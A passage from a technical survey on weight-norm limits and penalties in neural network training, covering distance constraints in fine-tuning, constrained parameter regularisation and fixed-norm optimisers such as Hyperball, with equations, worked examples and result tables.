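The histograms and loss curves also cover only Pets, and the only distance penalty they include is the row-sum penalty. They cannot explain why the Frobenius penalty did worse, though on Pets with EfficientNetB0 that penalty did slightly better than the Frobenius constraint.

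The row-sum penalty has a more specific weakness, because its gradient acts only on the row with the largest total. In the example above, it would pull back only the first row. In a layer with 512 rows, the penalty normally acts on one row per step, whereas the projection shrinks every row that exceeds the limit. This may be why the row-sum penalty hardly changed ResNet-101's accuracy on Butterfly, Flowers or Pets. A penalty that summed the excess over all rows would have made a fairer comparison.

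Adam may have put both penalties at a disadvantage because it rescales their gradients, whereas the projection acts after Adam's step. The Frobenius results are therefore the better evidence for a hard limit, and they show an average gain of about two points rather than seven.

### Selective penalties and learned limits

Later work suggests that which layers move matters as much as how strictly training limits their movement. *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine Tuning* (2023) learns a separate distance limit for each layer, alternating between updates to the weights and updates to the limits. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Finetuning* does this with less computation. Because the limits change during training, they are hard constraints only within a single training step.

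Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, returned to the Frobenius penalty but applied it selectively. At each step, their method pulls a layer back towards its pre-trained weights only if doing so would lower the training loss. At a strength of 1, the pull cancels any increase in that layer's distance during the step. This is the same as projecting the layer back to its previous distance, so the penalty behaves like a constraint whenever it is applied.

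They compared the methods on a task that requires labelling every pixel of an image, after fine-tuning on clean images only. The scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, in per cent:

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 66.03 | 44.00 |
| Frobenius penalty on all layers | 73.47 | 56.70 |
| Learned limits, 2023 method | 72.56 | 56.96 |
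| Learned limits, faster version | 73.79 | 58.45 |
| Selective penalty | 74.27 | 60.06 |

The ordinary penalty gave most of the improvement here and beat one of the two constrained methods on clean images. But on ImageNet it scored 83.44%, slightly below fine-tuning without it (83.66%). The faster method of learning the limits reached 84.19%, and the selective penalty reached 84.21%.

Tian and colleagues also tested MARS-SP, which scored 66.24% on the clean images and so had almost no effect. They describe it as a penalty, which is how Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil used the name. But *fast trainable projection for robust finetuning* describes MARS-SP as a distance constraint shared by all layers. If the tested version was a constraint, then a hard row-sum limit failed to help on a task where the Frobenius penalty gained seven points.

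Tian and colleagues tested more cleanly whether distance itself matters by varying the penalty strength. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, to classify clip art, then tested it on photographs, sketches, quick drawings and paintings. Two runs, one with the ordinary penalty and one with the selective penalty, ended at the same total distance from the pre-trained weights, 0.34. The ordinary penalty gave 78.90% accuracy on clip art and 41.13% on the other kinds of image, while the selective penalty gave 80.67% and 45.27%. No strength of the ordinary penalty raised accuracy on the other images above 41.76%, and fine-tuning with no penalty gave 41.34%. Total distance therefore did not determine how well the model generalised, and a limit on total distance that allowed one of the two solutions would also have allowed the other.

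Freezing part of a network amounts to setting that part's distance limit to zero. In *MAPS* (2025), a robot-control model built from a vision-language model had to place a bowl on a plate. Freezing the model's pre-trained parts preserved its ability to locate the bowl in the image but impaired its judgement of depth.

### Distance limits for large language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large language models, freezes each pre-trained matrix and trains a small correction to add to it. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and its norm is exactly the distance from the pre-trained weights. Weight decay on the two thin matrices is therefore a kind of distance penalty. Tian and colleagues made that weight decay selective and raised the average accuracy of LLaMA-7B with LoRA on eight tests of common-sense reasoning from 74.7% to 77.8%. However, they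 took the lower figure from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the experiment.

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2025), in *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation*, impose a hard limit by rewriting the correction so that it can never exceed a chosen norm. The simplest case has one row vector $a$ and one row vector $b$, scaled so that $\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2=1$. The correction is $2s\,b^\top a$, and its norm is

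$$2s\,\|a\|\,\|b\| \;\le\; s\,(\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2) = s .$$

The optimiser can adjust the underlying numbers freely, and the correction stays within the limit $s$.

Limiting the distance from the pre-trained weights mainly helped fine-tuning tolerate high learning rates. With a well-chosen rate, it added little accuracy on the new task. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-70B on mathematics problems at three learning rates. At the lowest, the bounded method scored 87.1% and LoRA 86.2%. At the middle rate, the bounded method scored 85.4% and LoRA 86.2%. At the highest, ten times the lowest, LoRA failed to train, while the bounded method still scored 83.3%. Across three smaller models and two kinds of task, the best scores averaged 52.3 with the bound and 51.6 with LoRA.

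Fine-tuning within a fixed distance of the pre-trained weights preserved much more of what the model already knew than LoRA did. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on the house numbers in SVHN, LoRA reduced its ImageNet accuracy from about 80% to below 10%. The bounded method kept most of the original accuracy and learned the new task about as well. Stopping LoRA early would not have solved the problem, because ImageNet accuracy fell sharply before SVHN accuracy had levelled off. But the main experiments do not include a tuned distance penalty, so they show that staying close to the pre-trained weights helps, not that a hard limit is the best way to do it.

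The way a method enforces the limit can matter as much as the limit. *DeLoRA* (Bini, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) rescales LoRA's correction to control its size, but training normally adjusts the bound, so it is not a fixed constraint. Wang and colleagues tested a version with the bound fixed at 10 and found it about ten percentage points less accurate than their own method with the same bound. The fixed version's correction reached a norm of only about 2.5. DeLoRA starts at the edge of the set of corrections it can reach, which restricts the directions it can move in, whereas Wang and colleagues' method starts at the centre.

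## Separate norm limits for each weight matrix in place of weight decay

Constrained parameter regularisation (CPR) gives every weight matrix its own size limit and enforces it by strengthening or weakening weight decay on that matrix. Franke, Hefenbrock and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Improving Deep Learning Optimization through Constrained Parameter Regularization*, and the final version appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. A small language model trained with CPR needed two-thirds as many training steps to match the score of one trained with AdamW. Most other gains were smaller, and one disappeared in a later comparison with equal tuning. Part of the benefit on images seems to come from changing the strength of weight decay during training, which does not require a limit.

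### The augmented Lagrangian method

Let $R(W_j)$ be half the sum of the squared entries of matrix $j$, and $c_j$ its limit. Training should minimise the loss $E$ while keeping $R(W_j)\le c_j$ for every matrix. For a single matrix, this is the same as minimising the maximum of the Lagrangian over all $\lambda\ge 0$. If the matrix is within its limit, the maximum is at $\lambda=0$ and only the loss remains. If the matrix exceeds the limit, the maximum is infinite, so gradient descent cannot use it. The augmented Lagrangian method makes it smooth by charging for any move of $\lambda$ away from its previous value $\lambda_t$:

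$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; E(W)+\lambda\,\bigl(R(W)-c\bigr)-\frac{(\lambda-\lambda_t)^2}{2\mu}.$$

For fixed weights, this is a downward parabola in $\lambda$. It peaks at $\lambda_t+\mu(R(W)-c)$, or at zero if that number is negative. While the multiplier is positive, substituting the peak back in gives

$$E(W)+\lambda_t\bigl(R(W)-c\bigr)+\frac{\mu}{2}\bigl(R(W)-c\bigr)^2 .$$

The last term is a squared penalty, like the one that gave the right solution for the non-convex loss $1-w^2$ after a plain penalty had failed.

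The standard method minimises this expression fully before it updates $\lambda$. That would take too long for a neural network, so Franke and colleagues update the multiplier at every training step. Adam first takes its usual step. The algorithm then moves each matrix's multiplier $\lambda_j$ to the peak given above and shrinks the matrix:

$$W_j \leftarrow W_j^{\text{Adam}}-\lambda_j W_j ,$$

where $W_j$ on the right, which also determines the new multiplier, is the matrix before Adam's step. This is weight decay, with a strength that differs between matrices and changes at every step. Unlike AdamW, CPR does not multiply this strength by the learning rate, so it does not automatically weaken as the learning rate falls.

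Here are three steps for one matrix, with invented numbers. The limit on half the squared norm is 0.5, so the norm can be at most 1. The starting norm is 1.02, $\mu$ is 1, and each Adam step increases the norm by 0.01 without changing the matrix's direction.

| Step | Norm before | Half the squared norm | Excess over 0.5 | New multiplier | Norm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0200 | 0.5202 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 | 1.0094 |
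| 2 | 1.0094 | 0.5094 | 0.0094 | 0.0296 | 0.9895 |
| 3 | 0.9895 | 0.4895 | −0.0105 | 0.0192 | 0.9805 |

The matrix is still too large at step 2, so the multiplier keeps rising. By step 3 the norm is below 1, but the multiplier is still positive and keeps shrinking the matrix. At a fourth step the multiplier would fall to zero, and the matrix could grow freely again. A projection would have set the norm to exactly 1 at the first step.

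In short runs of a small language model, Franke and colleagues varied $\mu$, which sets how fast the multiplier responds, from 0.01 to 10 with almost no effect on the result. They used $\mu = 1$ everywhere else.

### Four ways to set the limits

A large network has dozens of matrices, and choosing a limit for each by hand would be impractical. Franke and colleagues tested four rules:

- Give every matrix the same limit.
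- Set each limit to a fixed multiple of the matrix's size before training.
- Train without limits for a chosen number of steps, then use each matrix's current size as its limit (a warm start).
- Set each limit when the matrix's growth first starts to slow down.

The last rule needs no setting of its own. If successive checks give sizes of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.8, the increases are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The last increase is the first to be smaller than the one before it, so the limit becomes 1.8. Different matrices reach this point at different times. In one language-model run, a matrix in the fifth layer got its limit at step 7,400 of 200,000.

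Under the last two rules, the size of the limit depends on the learning rate and on how fast the weights grow early in training, so nobody chooses it directly.

### Results on images and in fine-tuning

The table below compares the best results for weight decay and CPR. The figures are accuracies in per cent, except for segmentation, where they measure the overlap between predicted and true regions.

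| Task | Weight-decay values tried | Weight decay | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 5 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer | 3 | 79.16 | 79.84 |
| ImageNet, larger vision transformer | 3 | 80.56 | 81.19 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuning CLIP | 5 | 75.39 | 75.52 |
| Segmenting abdominal organs | 5 | 83.99 | 84.23 |
| Segmenting the heart | 5 | 92.92 | 93.18 |
| Segmenting brain tumours | 5 | 76.22 | 76.65 |

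CPR did better in every row, but by at most 1.2 points. The ImageNet baselines were also not fully tuned, since the best weight-decay coefficient for both vision transformers was 0.5, the largest tried. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.5 improved the larger model by two points, so an even larger coefficient might have narrowed the gap.

Franke and colleagues recommend waiting twice as long as the learning rate's warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak, before setting the limits. This default scored 79.61% on the larger vision transformer, almost a point below the best weight decay. Waiting too long can lower the score much more. On abdominal organs, setting the limits after 3,000 steps gave the best score, 84.23, but setting them after 4,000 gave 55.41.

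They also used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, on 100,000 artificially generated questions about biomedical research, with three random seeds. Accuracy rose by at most 3.9 points with AdamW and 4.2 with CPR, a difference too small to separate from the variation between seeds. The growth-based rule did worse here because the growth of some matrices never slowed.

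An earlier workshop paper, *New Horizons in Parameter Regularization* (2023), tested CPR on grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but generalises only much later. A one-layer transformer learning modular addition showed this delay with AdamW, and CPR almost removed it. However, Franke and colleagues chose CPR's limit with a small search and compared CPR with AdamW at only one weight-decay coefficient, 1.0.

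None of these experiments used adversarial examples. The closest test used a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, on which the best accuracies were 63.9% (standard deviation 0.74) with CPR and 63.2% with AdamW. Franke and colleagues do not claim that CPR has any particular benefit on noisy data.

### Two-thirds of the training budget

The most striking result comes from training GPT-2 models on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Franke and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. For the small model, with 124 million weights, they tried three weight-decay coefficients at each of three learning rates. AdamW's best perplexity was 18.23, while CPR with the growth-based rule reached 17.97. For a model with 354 million weights, trained at one learning rate, AdamW reached 16.04 and CPR reached 15.58.

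The gap for the small model is only 0.014 in loss, but loss falls slowly late in training, so even a small gap takes many steps to close. According to the PyPI page for the method's software, *Constrained Parameter Regularization for PyTorch*, CPR's result after 200,000 steps was equivalent to training for 50% longer with AdamW.

Coarse tuning of weight decay probably does not explain the gap. At AdamW's best learning rate, the three coefficients gave perplexities of 18.45, 18.23 and 18.86. A parabola through these points has a minimum of about 18.2, still above CPR's best of 17.97. CPR was also less sensitive to the learning rate, with perplexities between 17.97 and 18.03 at all three rates.

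The advantage may not last in longer training or at larger scale. In the workshop paper, the small model's perplexity was 0.16 lower with CPR than with AdamW after 200,000 steps and 0.11 lower after 400,000, although neither method was retuned for the longer run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) found that many published speedups over AdamW were smaller against a well-tuned baseline. The fastest optimisers in that study were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million weights but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. CPR reached AdamW's score in two-thirds of the steps, a 1.5-fold speedup, but Franke and colleagues did not pre-train a language model larger than 354 million weights.

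CPR adds little computation. With the largest batches that fit in memory, each step took between 0.4% less and 5.8% more time than with AdamW.

### A limit, separate treatment or better timing?

CPR differs from ordinary weight decay in three ways. It has a limit, it treats matrices separately, and its strength varies during training. The CIFAR-100 experiments include methods with only some of these features. These are their best mean accuracies over three seeds, in per cent, with standard deviations:

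| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed weight decay | 75.4 ± 0.3 |
| Total norm of all weights held at one value | 75.9 ± 0.4 |
| Weight decay scaled by gradient size (AdaDecay) | 75.9 ± 0.3 |
| Weight decay that falls to a tenth of its initial strength | 76.1 ± 0.1 |
| CPR, same limit for every matrix | 75.8 ± 0.3 |
| CPR, limit proportional to initial size | 76.4 ± 0.5 |
| CPR, limit set when growth slows | 76.3 ± 0.2 |
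| CPR, limit set after a warm start | 76.6 ± 0.2 |

Decreasing weight decay over time gave 0.7 of CPR's 1.2-point gain, with one coefficient for the whole network and no limit. CPR with the same limit for every matrix did slightly worse than this schedule. A limit alone therefore did not give the full gain, and fitting the limits to individual matrices seems to help as well. The differences between the better methods are small for three seeds, so the exact shares are uncertain.

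The change in norms during training also suggests that timing matters. In the GPT-2 runs, AdamW and CPR ended with similar norms, but the norms first rose much higher under AdamW. Loss fell faster at first with AdamW, but CPR overtook it later.

In principle, weight decay could exactly reproduce the weights from any CPR run. One could record every multiplier at every step, then repeat the run without the limit, from the same starting weights and with the same data order, using the recorded values as weight-decay strengths. The limit's practical advantage is that it automatically chooses thousands of strengths that nobody could tune by hand, but this does not require a hard limit.

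The language-model gain is harder to explain. Franke and colleagues reported no GPT-2 results with a decreasing weight-decay schedule or a single total limit. They did test AdaDecay, which reached a perplexity of 18.24 in a single run, no better than AdamW. Varying the strength of weight decay therefore does not help in itself, so how CPR varies it must matter. One untested explanation is that CPR's decay does not depend on the learning rate.

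Later methods have improved language models without norm limits. *AlphaDecay* (2025) gives each module its own weight-decay coefficient. It achieved lower perplexity than uniform weight decay in LLaMA models with 60 million to 1 billion weights, at all three base decay strengths tested. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies decay selectively and reports lower loss than standard decay across several optimisers and in models of up to 2 billion weights. Both results show that a better-targeted penalty can also beat ordinary weight decay, though they don't show that norm limits are useless.

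The choice of optimiser mattered as much as CPR. On CIFAR-100, plain stochastic gradient descent with tuned weight decay reached 76.9% accuracy, slightly above the best result for Adam with CPR. Adding CPR to gradient descent raised accuracy to 77.3% with a warm start but lowered it to 75.0% with the growth-based rule.

### Equal tuning and later work

Blauth, Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Optimizer Benchmark*, gave AdamW and CPR the same tuning effort, with 250 trials of an automated search for each method on each of four small tasks. They then retrained the best settings with three seeds. These are the results at the end of training:

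| Task | AdamW | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy (%) | 77.18 ± 0.14 | 77.10 ± 0.20 |
| Molecules, ranking score (higher is better) | 75.86 ± 0.35 | 76.86 ± 1.06 |
| Citation network, accuracy (%) | 81.40 ± 0.35 | 79.50 ± 0.61 |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | 0.401 ± 0.005 | 0.399 ± 0.005 |

Blauth and colleagues conclude that the two methods performed similarly. Their CIFAR-100 result matters most because it comes from the same type of network as the original experiment, where CPR had led by 1.2 points. In their test, AdamW did better than either method had in the original experiment. This suggests that the original baseline could have been improved, although the training set-ups may have differed in other ways.

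Franke and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so this was not an independent replication, though they had no obvious reason to favour AdamW. No other group appears to have repeated the language-model comparison.

Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) later used a simpler limit in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*. They kept the length of each unit's weight vector at or below 1, without multipliers or weight decay. They chose an upper limit rather than an exact length so that a weight vector could still shrink to zero. Their GPT models converged up to 40% faster than a standard design, although each step took less than 3% longer. But they also replaced most of the normalisation layers and changed the residual connections, so the speedup cannot be credited to the weight limit alone.

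## Fixed weight norms in language-model pretraining

Constrained parameter regularisation lets a matrix's norm fall below its limit, whereas some newer optimisers for language models hold each matrix's norm at a fixed value and drop weight decay. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the best known of these, Hyperball. In the paper's larger models, Hyperball needed less training text than weight decay to reach a given loss. Later papers found that an ordinary optimiser can largely reproduce the effect with a different learning-rate schedule.

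### Scale invariance and weight decay

Most current language models contain RMSNorm layers. Such a layer divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. If a weight matrix outputs (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the division gives (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the matrix changes its output to (6, 8), but the root mean square doubles too, so the result is again (0.85, 1.13). The loss is therefore scale-invariant in that matrix:

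$$L(cW)=L(W)\quad\text{for every } c>0 .$$

A penalty on the norm of such a matrix cannot restrict what the network computes, because dividing the matrix by 1,000 would make the penalty almost zero without changing any output. Weight decay still improves training, so it must work in some other way.

The weight matrix can be treated as one long vector with a length $R$ (its Frobenius norm) and a direction. Only the direction affects the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the vector. If the optimiser's update has length $U$ and is also perpendicular, a step with learning rate $\eta$ turns the vector by about $\eta U/R$ radians, so a longer vector turns less.

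Each perpendicular step also makes the vector slightly longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. Without weight decay it keeps growing and turns more and more slowly, even at a constant learning rate. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, each step changes the length by

$$R^2 \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)^2R^2+\eta^2U^2 .$$

Growth and shrinkage cancel when $R \approx U\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, and each step then turns the vector by about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$ radians. The turning speed therefore depends on the learning rate and the weight-decay coefficient only through their product. Wen and colleagues extended the calculation to optimisers with momentum, assuming the gradients are pure noise. Momentum changes the constants, but the turning speed still depends on the product.

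Two AdamW runs tested whether weight decay helps by limiting the size of the weights. One used a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, the other 0.004 and 0.1. The product of learning rate and weight decay is the same in both runs, but the formula predicts norms twice as large in the second. The norms of the two attention matrices measured were roughly twice as large in the second run, but the training losses were almost identical. If weight decay helped in this way, the losses should have differed.

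Real transformers are only approximately scale-invariant, because some of their matrices have no normalisation layer directly after them.

Faster turning often raises the loss at first and lowers it later. Wen and colleagues compare the loss to a river valley with steep sides. Large steps bounce the weights between the sides, which keeps the loss high, but they also carry the weights further downstream. When the learning rate falls near the end of training, the bouncing dies down and the loss drops to reflect the extra progress. Faster turning may also help explain why constrained parameter regularisation overtook AdamW late in training, though nobody appears to have tested this.

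### The Hyperball update

Hyperball controls the turning speed directly and works with any base optimiser. Its main versions are AdamH, based on Adam, and MuonH, based on Muon. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to the same size, which makes the update equally large in every direction it covers.

Let $R$ be the Frobenius norm of a matrix at the start of training. At each step, the base optimiser computes an update $u$. Hyperball rescales $u$ to length $R$, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights. It then rescales the weights to norm $R$:

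$$W \leftarrow R\,\frac{\widetilde W}{\|\widetilde W\|_F},\qquad \widetilde W = W-\eta R\,\frac{u}{\|u\|_F}.$$

Take a matrix with just two entries, $W=(3,4)$, so that $R=5$. Let the update be (8, −6) and the learning rate 0.1.

1. The update has length 10, so rescaling it to length 5 gives (4, −3).
2. Subtracting a tenth of this from the weights gives (2.6, 4.3), which has length 5.02.
3. Rescaling to length 5 gives (2.59, 4.28).

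The weights have turned by 5.7 degrees. An update of (80, −60) would have given the same result, because Hyperball ignores the update's length. An ordinary optimiser that took the same step of length 0.5 from weights of (6, 8) would have turned them by only 2.9 degrees. (In practice, learning rates are nearer 0.015, which gives a turn of just under one degree.)

Adding weight decay to Hyperball would change very little, since the final rescaling undoes any shrinkage. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) proves that weight decay has no effect here to first order in the learning rate.

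Fixing the norm need not remove any function that the network can represent. Suppose a matrix reads the output of an RMSNorm layer with gains $\gamma$. It computes

$$W\,(\gamma\odot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)),$$

where $h$ is the layer's input and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Multiplying $W$ by $c$ and dividing $\gamma$ by $c$ leaves the result unchanged. If the best matrix has norm 20 and Hyperball fixes the norm at 5, the network can use a quarter of that matrix with gains four times as large. Hyperball leaves the gains free for this reason, and applies the constraint only to the matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers. The argument is less complete for a matrix that follows an activation function instead of a normalisation layer, because it has no gains of its own to make up the difference.

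One alternative to fixing weight norms directly is to build the normalisation into the layer, as spectral normalisation does. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) points out that doing this with each row lets the network represent the same functions as fixing the row norms, but changes the path of training.

### Results against weight decay

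Wen and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion weights on one to eight times the amount of text that a standard rule recommends for that size. AdamW would have needed about 10% more text to match the final loss of Muon with weight decay, and 20 to 30% more to match that of MuonH. The gap between AdamW and MuonH grew with longer training. Much of MuonH's advantage over AdamW comes from Muon itself. The ratio of the two text requirements (1.2 to 1.3 divided by 1.1) suggests that Muon uses text 9 to 18% more efficiently with the fixed norm than with weight decay.

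A smaller experiment, on a model with 130 million weights, better isolates the effect of norm control. The learning rate was tuned separately for each of several training lengths, from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens. MuonH had a lower loss than Muon with weight decay at every length. Curves fitted to the results level off at a loss of 3.065 for MuonH and 3.079 for Muon with weight decay.

The largest test trained a model with 8 billion weights on 159 billion tokens. MuonH finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings of both runs by hand. The runs also differed in base optimiser, not just in norm control.

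Fixed norms helped less on a public benchmark where other people had tuned the competitors. Track 3 of modded-nanogpt fixes the data and a model with 124 million weights, and contestants change only the optimiser and its settings. According to Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run coding agents on the task, the aim is to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. These are the steps that Wen and colleagues report for a loss just below 3.28:

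| Base optimiser | With weight decay | With fixed norms |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 5,625 | 4,875 |
| Muon | 3,325 | 3,325 |
| NorMuon, a variant of Muon | 3,250 | 3,250 |

Adam gained 13%, while Muon and NorMuon saved no steps and ended with losses only about 0.001 lower. Wen and colleagues describe the Muon baseline as tuned and the AdamW baseline as a single run, so weaker tuning of the AdamW baseline may explain part of Adam's gain.

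### Learning rates for larger models

A fixed norm might also make it easier to reuse a small model's learning rate in a larger one. When Wen and colleagues varied the depth from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 for both Hyperball versions, 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with weight decay. With Hyperball, it also varied by a factor of about 1.4 when they increased the width from 128 to 2,048. They tried learning rates spaced a factor of 1.4 apart, so the best rate under Hyperball moved by one step on the grid.

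*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* disputes that this works as depth increases. In its experiments, MuonH's best learning rate halved, from 0.016 to 0.008, as models grew from 8 to 24 layers, with width increasing in proportion. The proposed reason is that a residual network adds up the outputs of all its layers, so small changes in many layers accumulate. Reducing both the learning rate and each layer's contribution as depth increased kept the best base learning rate between 0.014 and 0.016. Wen and colleagues arranged the normalisation layers differently, which may account for some of the disagreement.

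The same paper found almost no difference between well-tuned optimisers at a small scale. With 208 million weights, Muon reached a best loss of 2.479 after a joint search over learning rate and weight decay, and MuonH reached 2.475. At the largest scale, 3.8 billion weights, MuonH was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as Muon under HyperP, the paper's own rules for changing the learning rate with size, but 0.70 times as efficient without them.

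The 1.58-fold advantage is not clear evidence for the constraint. HyperP lowers the learning rate as the amount of training text grows, but the rules for the Muon baseline do not. The training text grew about 18-fold, in proportion to model size, so this adjustment alone reduced MuonH's learning rate by a factor of about 2.5. Muon might have benefited from a similar reduction.

### Copying Hyperball without the constraint

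If Hyperball helps by changing the turning speed, adjusting the learning rate of an ordinary optimiser should give the same benefit. Three papers from 2026 tested this.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the effective learning rate as the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. The researchers trained pairs of models with different learning rates and norms but the same effective learning rate at every step. In 26 such comparisons, the loss curves differed by a median of 0.0025 and never by more than 0.005 on average. Changing only the random starting weights made a larger difference, 0.011, and changing the order of the data made one of 0.016.

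They then adjusted only the learning rate of Muon with weight decay, so that its effective learning rate matched that of MuonH. After an initial disturbance, the two loss curves differed by an average of 0.0012. The same method matched the loss curve of AdamW without weight decay to that of AdamW with weight decay, to within 0.0048.

In another experiment, they let the norms grow faster late in training than under weight decay, so the weights turned more slowly. The final loss was lower than with weight decay, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that small norms are useful in themselves.

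The match is not exact for every design. It became about eight times worse when Liu and colleagues both removed the normalisation inside the attention layers and fixed the gains of the other normalisation layers. Fixing the gains makes the network more scale-invariant, so scale invariance alone cannot explain why the match is usually so close.

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, reached a similar conclusion by measuring the angle by which each update turned the weights. MuonH had a higher loss than Muon with weight decay early in training and a lower one later. The researchers first tested whether this was because Hyperball removes the part of each update that points along the weights, but that part had little direct effect on the angle. Changing only the learning rate made each optimiser largely reproduce the other's loss curve.

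Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTransfer*, proved that the two kinds of optimiser are equivalent for scale-invariant networks. Their method makes Hyperball follow an ordinary optimiser by keeping a record, $s$, of the norm that the unconstrained matrix would have. The gradient of a scale-invariant loss is inversely proportional to the norm, so the method multiplies Hyperball's gradient by $R/s$ before adding it to the momentum. Both optimisers then compute the same update $u$. Hyperball takes its step with the learning rate

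$$\eta^H=\frac{\eta\,\|u\|}{(1-\eta\lambda)\,s},$$

and the method updates $s$.

For example, suppose the unconstrained weights are (6, 8), the Hyperball weights are (3, 4), and the update is (8, −6). With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, the unconstrained weights become (5.2, 8.6). The formula gives Hyperball a learning rate of 0.1 × 10 / 10 = 0.1, so its weights become (2.6, 4.3) before the final rescaling. The two vectors point in the same direction, so the losses are equal. The new value of $s$ is 10.05, the length of (5.2, 8.6), and the same argument applies at the next step.

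The method also works in reverse, making Muon follow MuonH. Yuan and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on 3 billion tokens and obtained these final losses:

| Network | Final learning rate | Muon | MuonH | Muon copying MuonH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully scale-invariant | Zero | 3.213 | 3.210 | 3.210 |
| Ordinary | Zero | 3.217 | 3.212 | 3.213 |
| Ordinary | 10% of peak | 3.238 | 3.238 | 3.238 |

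The copies are almost perfect, and the original differences are small. Every run used the same random seed. The largest gap between Muon and MuonH is 0.005, less than half the variation between seeds that Liu and colleagues measured over whole loss curves in a similar model.

On the ordinary network, however, the copying version of Muon computes its gradients after rescaling the weights to norm $R$, so it does not entirely remove the constraint. Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on this point because it changed only the learning rate.

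Yuan and colleagues also showed that giving Muon and MuonH the same learning-rate schedule can make the comparison unfair. When they lowered both learning rates to 10% of their peaks, MuonH's turning speed fell to exactly 10% of its peak, but Muon's fell to an average of 4.7% because its weight norms had changed. Lowering MuonH's learning rate to 4.7% of its peak instead improved its loss from 3.238 to 3.221. They concluded that MuonH remains better after this correction, but they left Muon's schedule unchanged. Muon reached a loss of 3.217 when its learning rate fell to zero.

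### What the fixed norm adds in practice

Hyperball uses one simple learning-rate schedule, whereas an ordinary optimiser would need a different learning rate for each matrix at each step to turn the weights at the same speeds. Constrained parameter regularisation has a similar practical advantage.

The learning-rate schedule still needs tuning. On modded-nanogpt, Xiao and colleagues lowered MuonH's learning rate quickly at first, to 24% of its peak by the middle of training, compared with 50% under a linear decrease. With this schedule, MuonH reached the target in 3,150 steps, 175 fewer than in the tests by Wen and colleagues. In other runs, a fast early decrease lowered the loss sooner but left MuonH behind Muon at the end.

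In one case, a constraint worked where a stronger penalty failed. In *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a second, slower momentum term to Muon. This made the weights grow and their turning speed fall sharply, so the improvement in loss shrank to less than 0.01 by the end of training. Doubling weight decay from 0.1 to 0.2 brought the norms back to normal but raised the loss further. When they replaced weight decay with a fixed Frobenius norm, the new method outperformed Muon in models with 120 million to 2.3 billion weights. Liu and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a different learning-rate schedule might also have solved the problem.

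### Frobenius and spectral spheres

In matrix space, a sphere is the set of matrices with a fixed norm. Hyperball uses the Frobenius sphere, which fixes the sum of the squared singular values but not the largest singular value, known as the spectral norm. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with Hyperball's usual starting weights has a Frobenius norm of about 31.6 and a spectral norm of about 2. During training, its spectral norm could in principle rise to about 31.6 if all the other singular values fell to zero.

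Wen and colleagues chose the Frobenius norm because it takes little compute to calculate and their theory of turning speed uses it. They argue that the two norms give similar control unless a few singular values dominate the matrix. Muon's updates make this less likely because their non-zero singular values are all equal.

Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, fixed the spectral norm instead. This holds the largest singular value at a chosen level and lets the others vary below it. Their aim was to keep the signals inside the network at a stable size. (Muon with weight decay also limits the spectral norm in the long run, but less directly.)

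MuonSphere only rescales the matrix after a Muon step. The paper's main method, the spectral sphere optimiser, also improves the step itself. An update changes the spectral norm mainly through the direction that the matrix stretches most, so the optimiser adds a multiple of that direction to the averaged gradient before making the singular values equal. At every step, it searches for the multiple (a Lagrange multiplier) that leaves the spectral norm unchanged to first order, then rescales the matrix to remove the small remaining error.

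They compared the methods in models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over eight language tests:

| Optimiser | Time per step, compared with Muon | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.1% less | 54.75 |
| Muon | – | 55.26 |
| MuonSphere | 1.0% more | 56.19 |
| Spectral sphere optimiser | 11.4% more | 56.35 |

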